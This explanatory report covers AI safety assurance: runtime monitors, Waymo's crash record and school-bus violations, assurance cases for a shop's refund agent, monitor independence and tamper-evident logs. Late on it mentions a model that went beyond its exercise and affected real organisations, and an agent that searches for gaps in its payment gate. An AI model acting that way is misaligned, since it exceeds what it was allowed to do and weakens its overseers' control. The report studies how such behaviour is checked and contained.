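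Cao and colleagues restart their monitor in each episode, so its false-alarm limit applies to one episode at a time. They tested it on a robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, and stopped the arm at each alarm. The number of runs in which the arm left its permitted area fell from 83 to 19 of 180. To get this result they lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold, 40 runs still ended outside the area. (None of the fault-free runs raised an alarm.)

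Stopping the arm kept it inside its area, but with the faults it completed about 6% of its tasks whether or not the monitor stopped it. After the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the policy, the arm completed 56% of its tasks and left its area in only one run in 180.

### Failures that come before the alarm

In some of Cao and colleagues' runs, the arm left its permitted area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. A guaranteed false-alarm rate doesn't limit how long detection takes, since even a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero.

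The shop's test for a tenfold rise can't raise an alarm before the second violation, because one violation brings the wealth to at most $10. With unapproved $150 refunds, the shop loses little money by waiting for a second or third case. But if a single violation could empty the shop's bank account, the alarm would come too late. A more sensitive test would not solve this, because the first violation may be the one that empties the account. The shop needs a gate that blocks such payments. If one gets through, the shop should investigate it without waiting for statistical evidence.

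## The safety record of a driverless taxi fleet

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It is one of the few operators of an AI system with a large, public record in service. Outsiders can therefore check the aggregate claim that its cars have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets.

### How the comparison works

The crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from companies that operate automated cars. Waymo divides these counts by the number of miles its cars have driven without a human driver, a figure it publishes voluntarily. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways.

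The human benchmark needs two corrections. Crash rates are higher in dense districts than in quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. People also fail to report many crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. For injury crashes, Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% go unreported, so it counts every 68 police-reported crashes as 100. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting when it compares serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to it.

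By the end of June 2026 the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in the five metropolitan areas that the comparison covers:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
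| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The crash counts can be calculated from Waymo's percentages. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore have had 55/0.9482 = 58 serious crashes, which leaves three for Waymo, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval to show how much chance could distort a count of three crashes. The interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 expected crashes. If the expected number were 0.6, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more, and if it were 8.8, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Even 8.8 is only 15% of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

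The exact size of the reduction is less certain. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports, and if it can't get one in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

### What the record shows about deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The fleet has driven almost exactly that far, but not without fatal crashes. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports two in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. If each crash killed one person, the fleet would need about 578 million miles to meet the same standard.

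Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing deaths by miles gives Waymo a higher death rate than American drivers, who average one death per 80 million miles. That is true, but two deaths in 127 million miles are too few to support a firm conclusion. At the human rate, that distance would bring 1.6 deaths on average, with a 47% chance of at least two.

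The division also mixes units, because it counts every fatal crash that involves a Waymo car, while the human figure divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each car crashed after 100. A fair benchmark for a single fleet is therefore higher than the one Raifman used.

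The serious-injury category includes deaths. The two fatal crashes happened in San Francisco and in Tempe, near Phoenix, so they are probably two of the three serious crashes in the table. If there have been no other fatal crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used is well inside that interval.

Waymo can claim that crashes causing serious injury or death, taken together, are much rarer with its cars than with human drivers. It cannot yet claim the same for deaths alone, and its director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees. A lower death rate is plausible, but the rate might not be lower if a larger share of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, suspects that share could be larger because taxi passengers wear seat belts less often.

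Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will require about 2 billion miles of driving. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week in June, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace it would reach 2 billion in about eight more years, or sooner if it keeps growing.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper started with 1,692 crash reports that several companies had filed for 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicates, events off public roads and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car, which left 736.

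To account for under-reporting, they then read each crash description instead of raising the human figures as Waymo did. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% of the crashes would have been reported by this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers' judgments were subjective, but errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 of them. They dismissed 577 crashes in total, including other companies' crashes.

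The results varied more between cities. This table sets the city figures from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) beside Waymo's later figures for injury crashes:

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
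| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The Austin result comes from a small sample, because Waymo started there only in 2024. San Francisco's smaller gap is harder to explain, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If people there report fewer minor crashes, the human crash rate looks too low. Waymo's correction would not fix this, because it applies one national estimate of under-reporting to every city.

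The study's analysis is independent of Waymo, but both of its comparisons rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids relying on the mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. In Waymo's figures, for example, collisions between vehicles at intersections would make up 39% of human drivers' injury crashes but make up only 8% of Waymo's. Such a comparison matches the mileage studies on where the improvement is largest, but it can't show how often the cars crash.

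Nobody can calculate comparable rates for the other driverless fleets, because US rules don't require companies to publish mileage and most don't. Teoh and colleagues also call their method unsustainable, since researchers can't keep reading every crash report as fleets grow.

### Objections and replies

Zipper collected several objections in January 2026, before the IIHS study. Liu said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controls what it releases. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The IIHS study addresses part of the complaint, but not Liu's request for designed experiments that control for weather and road conditions.

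Another objection is that Waymo has driven mostly on slower urban streets. This doesn't bias either analysis, because both leave freeways out of the human figures, but it means their findings don't extend to freeways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on the roads that the IIHS study excluded. Neither analysis adjusts for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

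Koopman points out that Waymo's cars are often empty. In California, about half their miles have no passenger, so a car carries 0.5 people on average. A taxi with a driver, and a passenger half the time, carries 1.5, so he would expect a third as much harm to occupants of Waymo's cars even if both crashed equally often. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that airbags deploy whether or not its car is occupied. Airbag crashes are down 82%, the same as injuries, and injury crashes involving pedestrians are down 93%. Empty cars therefore can't account for most of the difference.

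Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that safety figures mean little without details of the human help the cars receive. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. The company cites an outside audit that found this service follows industry practice. The crash record rightly includes the staff's work, since they are part of the system. But it would be weaker evidence of the safety of a fleet with fewer staff per car or less experienced staff.

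### Passing stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and to stay stopped. Passing one is a violation even if no one gets hurt.

Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes drove on when they should have kept waiting for a school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses, and after the change it sometimes classified a waiting taxi as being in the school bus's way.

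On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

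Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. The Austin school district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 illegal passes by 20 November. Five came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo refused.

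Violations continued after every car had the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The rule is easy to write as a formula, but the grounding failed here because the human assistant answered incorrectly.

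By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News, and Talk1370 reports another case on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, which covered 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete.

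Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this doesn't mean that violations became more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period since has been longer and weekly mileage has roughly doubled. Calculating a rate would require the number of violations and the number of stopped school buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept its total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

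None of these passes caused a collision, so they do not affect the crash figures. The fleet can have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still break this rule repeatedly. The absence of collisions also does not show that the passes were safe. Even if the passes were independent and equally risky, 24 of them without a collision would show only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass.

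*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That comparison is relevant to the risk children face, and five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident. But the duty to stop doesn't depend on how other drivers behave, so Waymo's cars could be better than the average driver and still not comply with it.

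### Pooling software versions and cities

Waymo's figures combine every software version it has used without a driver, so a serious fault in one version may barely change them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. If it had also doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would have added about 12 crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

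Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates, counting miles from zero again. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by software version leaves too little data for firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of safety features such as automatic braking. It adds that most of the total miles are recent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so more than a third of the June total came from the first half of 2026.

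Whether a reset is practical depends on the claim being tested. To show with 95% confidence that a new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which takes three and a half weeks. A version as good as the fleet's record so far would have an 85% chance of passing this test. Showing that the new version is at least as good as that record would take about 270 million miles without a serious crash, or more than a year of driving. With regular resets, the fleet would never drive enough miles between them to support a conclusion about deaths.

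A fleet in a new city may have driven enough miles to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but too few to show the same for serious crashes. By June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and had about 7 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 56. That difference is convincing without data from other cities. Waymo had no serious crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The claim that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta therefore still depends on data from other cities. Their similar results make it more credible, as long as Atlanta's hazards resemble theirs.

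Some hazards are too rare to show up in the total. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. This led to another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. The five areas in the comparison also get almost no snow, so the 271 million miles provide little evidence of how the cars would drive in it.

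## Combining tests, proofs and monitors into one argument

The shop now has three kinds of evidence about R1, its rule that a refund above $100 needs prior approval: a proof about the payment gate, test results for the agent and a monitor on the payment log. None is enough on its own to decide whether to run the agent for another month. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power combine evidence like this in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

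### A small assurance case for R1

An assurance case starts with a claim, which here is that the agent will pay no refund above $100 without earlier approval in the coming month. The argument is that money can reach a customer only through the payment tool, the tool pays only what the gate has signed, and the gate signs nothing above $100 without an approval on file. The evidence includes a computer-checked proof about the gate and records of attempts to get around it. The case also lists the remaining doubts. The shop's doubts concern five assumptions:

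| Assumption | What would show that it is false | Chance of failure this month |
|---|---|---|
| Every way of giving a customer money goes through the gate | A credit to a customer that is missing from the gate's records | 0.5% |
| Only the gate can produce its signature | A signed payment with no matching gate decision | 0.2% |
| Only managers can create approvals | An approval from any other account, or a successful attempt using the agent's login | 0.2% |
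| The gate in use is the one the proof covers | Running code that differs from the verified code | 0.1% |
| The formula means what management intended | Managers objecting to refunds that the formula allows | 1% |

The percentages are the shop's own judgments. They go into a simple inequality:

P(violation) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(violation, given that all assumptions hold)

This is true because every violation happens either when some assumption has failed or when all of them hold. The proof makes the last term zero. The other term is at most the sum of the five chances, 2%, even if one intruder could break several assumptions at once. The shop can therefore claim at least a 98% chance of a month without violations. With testing alone, it would need about 58 million clean conversations to claim a 95% chance. But the 2% is an opinion, and a sceptic can dispute any row of the table.

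Further work on the proof can't reduce the 2%, because the proof starts from the assumptions. Monitoring can limit the damage when an assumption fails. Suppose the agent asks for an unapproved refund in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, or about 33 times a day, and a new tool bypasses the gate. If nobody notices for six months, the agent could make about 6,000 unapproved refunds. If the shop compares customers' credits with the gate's records every night, it would catch the problem after about 33. The assumptions are often the most useful thing to monitor after deployment, because a guarantee given beforehand holds only while they do.

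### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Now suppose the shop has no gate and relies on a filter that uses a language model. Multiplying the agent's 0.1% rate of unapproved requests by the filter's 1% miss rate gives the earlier figure of 10 violations per million conversations. But this is too low if some orders confuse both models. In this example, the 1% is an average over all conversations:

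| Conversations | Share | Agent makes an unapproved request | Filter would miss it | Violations per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing | 1% | 5% | 50% | 250 |
| Others | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 252 |

The true rate is 25 times the product, although both average rates are correct. In general, the rate at which both fail is the product plus the *covariance* of their difficulties, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that assessors seldom know this covariance and can't easily estimate it. They don't conclude that a second check is useless, and Airbus has long used separately designed flight-control software, apparently without a critical failure in the systems that use it. But it is hard to work out how much a second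 check helps in a particular system.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying the probabilities is valid. Their result grew out of work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would believe a claim that it had no faults. The target was for it to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

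They call such a backup *possibly perfect*. "Perfect" means that it will never fail in the way that matters, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random occasion, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. Then:

1. Both systems must fail for the reactor to be in danger, so if the backup is perfect, there is no danger.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main system does.
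3. The probability of a dangerous failure is therefore at most the probability that the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
4. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it doesn't make this occasion any harder for the main system. The two probabilities can be multiplied.

P(dangerous failure) ≤ p_A × p_B

The paper extends this result to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm. For the shop, p_A is 1 in 1,000. The first four doubts in its table add up to a 1% chance that the gate, with everything connected to it, is imperfect. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 1 violation in 100,000 conversations.

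Multiplying the filter's rates gave the same figure, but this one means something different. The filter's 1% was the share of requests it misses, whereas the gate's 1% is the chance that it has any flaw. The shop should expect a 99% chance of no violations from this source and a 1% chance of up to 1,000 in a month. The average is 10, but a month with about 10 is unlikely.

The fourth step needs care when people can look for flaws. If fraudsters discover a gap in the gate, they will use it, whereas a fault in a reactor's backup doesn't make accidents more common. The share of conversations with an unapproved request might then rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, which would raise the bound to 1 in 2,000. An agent that searches for ways around its restrictions would have the same effect. The shop should therefore use the request rate it would expect if a flaw became known, though that rate is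 hard to estimate from past logs.

### Doubts that affect both parts

The shop's fifth doubt, that the formula may not mean what management intended, doesn't fit this calculation. If the shop misread its own policy, the mistake is probably in the agent's instructions as well as in the gate. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such common faults and assume that the system always fails if one exists:

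P(dangerous failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates when there is no common fault. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because they think some doubt of this kind always remains.

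The shop's C is 1%, so the formula would give a useless bound of just over 1%. The formula is too pessimistic here, because a misread policy would matter only in some conversations. If split refunds are the main worry and occur in at most 1% of conversations, this doubt adds 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. That is still ten times the bound from the other four doubts. Reviewing split refunds with the managers for an afternoon would probably strengthen the case for R1 more than another month of testing.

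An assessor may also have only a confidence level for each estimate. For this case, Littlewood and Rushby cite a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the shop is 95% sure that p_A is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that p_B is below 1 in 100, it can be 85% sure that the product is below 1 in 100,000, even if the two beliefs are linked.

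### Could a language model be the monitor?

A language model that checks another model's work can't be "possibly perfect" in this sense, because a single missed violation disproves perfection and language models used as monitors are known to miss some. p_B is therefore 1, and the bound equals the agent's own failure rate, so adding the monitor doesn't lower it. The monitor may still stop most violations, but to claim credit for that, the shop would have to measure how often the agent and the monitor fail together.

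*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" backup, whose failures are so rare that they make no practical difference. If the shop accepts as quasi-perfect a monitor that misses at most 1 request in 10 million, the bound rises by at most 1 in 10 million. But demonstrating that rate for a language model would take more testing than the shop could do.

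A language model could, however, write the monitor. The monitor would be an ordinary program, so a proof checker can verify it regardless of who wrote it. This works for R1, where the monitor only compares fields in a log. It doesn't work for the rule against revealing a customer's address, unless the shop replaces that rule with a stricter one about which files the agent may open.

A monitor can be implemented correctly and still check the wrong condition. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The monitor worked as specified, but the rates were real because the aircraft was out of control. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want separate estimates of the chance that a monitor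 is flawed and of how well the condition it checks matches the real danger.

### Safe use of AI or safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby generalise this preference for simple outside checks. They want engineers to assure the safe *use* of AI rather than try to make the AI itself trustworthy, which they consider intractable. Training can suppress harmful outputs, but they expect it always to leave a huge number of individually rare defects. An engineer who knows what a system is for can also identify the possible harms and work out how reliable each part must be, which is impossible for a general-purpose model considered alone. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to focus on the deployed system, and to require or encourage outside monitoring, separation of components and safe ways to fail.

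R1 suits Bloomfield and Rushby's approach because a gate can enforce it. R3, the limit on refusing valid claims, doesn't suit it because no gate can tell which claims are valid. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents that do office work. If a guard needs AI, someone still has to make that AI reliable.

Improving the agent also strengthens the case for R1. In the product p_A × p_B, halving the agent's rate of unapproved requests halves the bound, just as halving the chance of a flawed gate does. The independence step is also more credible if the agent doesn't look for gaps. This is a practical concern because, in the Mythos 5 incident described earlier, the model went beyond its exercise and affected real organisations. Bloomfield and Rushby gave less weight to very capable systems because in October 2025 they thought artificial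 general intelligence was remote. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens that part of their argument. The case for giving up on alignment partly depends on it, though the case for outside guards does not.

### Turning assumptions into measurements

A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in an assurance case. If it crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, whether or not any harm has occurred. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses indicators in this way. The shop might choose these:

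| Indicator | Normal value | Investigate at |
|---|---|---|
| Payments with no matching gate decision | 0 | 1 |
| Approvals from accounts that don't belong to managers | 0 | 1 |
| Unapproved refunds that the agent requests | 33 a day | 60 a day |
| Orders whose separate refunds total more than $100 | 20 a day | 40 a day |

The third indicator shows why the shop shouldn't count violations alone. While the gate works, there are no violations however badly the agent behaves. If a new model made ten times as many unapproved requests, the bound on the violation rate would be ten times weaker, and the shop would see about 330 unapproved requests on the first day instead of 33. A month of data normally includes about 1,000 of these requests, enough to measure their rate with a relative error of about 3%.

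The choice of indicator matters as much as the threshold. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that one of the computers controlling the fuel pumps was giving correct commands that never reached the pumps. There was a separate low-fuel warning, but the aircraft used it only if both control computers had failed. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm early in the flight, whereas one that checked the computer's commands would have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the safety case instead of component requirements. For the shop, this means comparing the money customers received with managers' approvals, as well as checking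 that the gate's decisions are correct.

A software update can also make an assurance case outdated. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching a machine-readable record to each component. The record lists the property, the measurement method, the result, the test conditions and a *hash* of the component, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A program can then block a release if a required record is missing or falls short of a set standard. In the shop, changing the gate's code would change its hash, so the old proof would no longer count until someone reran it.

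Combining the records is harder. In one of Zhao's examples, two image classifiers have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the pair gets the lower score as a conservative estimate. That estimate can be too high. If the pair needs both models to be right and they fail on different images, the pair could be right only 40% of the time.

### Records that an outsider can trust

An auditor, insurer or regulator who wants to check the shop's case has to rely on its logs, which the shop could edit. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a way to make edits detectable. Their design, from the company AlphaBitCore, separates four jobs:

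1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A gateway allows or refuses it under a written set of permissions and signs the decision.
3. A recorder adds each event to a log, together with the hash of the previous event. Changing an old event would break the link to the next one.
4. A separate component, the only one with the necessary credentials, carries out allowed actions, but only after the recorder has confirmed that the event is in the log.

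The log also includes what the tools returned, so an auditor can replay the run. In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the checking program rejected every trace that the researchers had altered or that recorded an action without a valid gateway decision. Because the program was designed to reject such traces, this result shows that the prototype works as intended but provides little evidence about unexpected attacks. The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on one machine. A typical record takes 1.1 kilobytes, or about 1.1 gigabytes for a million conversations, although the saved tool outputs could multiply this by 10 to 100.

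Rhodes and Kang prove a bound with the same structure as the inequality for R1. The probability that the program accepts a record even though a promised guarantee failed is at most the sum of four probabilities: that someone breaks the cryptography, that an action is missing from the log, that an input was not declared, and that the recorder's clock is wrong. With modern cryptography the first is negligible, so nearly all the risk comes from the three practical failures.

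The design leaves several things unproved. A valid record shows that the agent stayed within its permissions, not that those permissions were sensible. If the shop allowed $500 vouchers, a record of one would be valid. The proof also assumes that nobody misuses the recorder's signing key. If the shop holds that key, it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. Sending the latest hash to the auditor every evening would make this detectable, because a rewritten log would no longer match that hash. The auditor would still need the bank statements to find payments that never entered the log.

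### Access for outside evaluators

An outsider can learn little from a service's records about how its model was trained or how it behaves before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

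The terms differ. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that it can require some redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower arrangements:

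| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

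All three may say publicly when such limits affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Many safety researchers share this view, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

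Even when an evaluator has broad access, the public can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might disagree. That is still better than relying on the company's own account, provided the evaluator is independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

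The shop could use these assessments to help estimate how a supplier's model will behave. They don't cover the shop's gate or approvals, which someone else would have to audit.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to monitor them after release. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still complies with the Act. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Refund handling is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the shop's agent would probably fall outside this duty.

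The US NHTSA order under which Waymo reports crashes was amended in June 2025 and now gives companies five days to report the most serious ones. The order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a driverless taxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.
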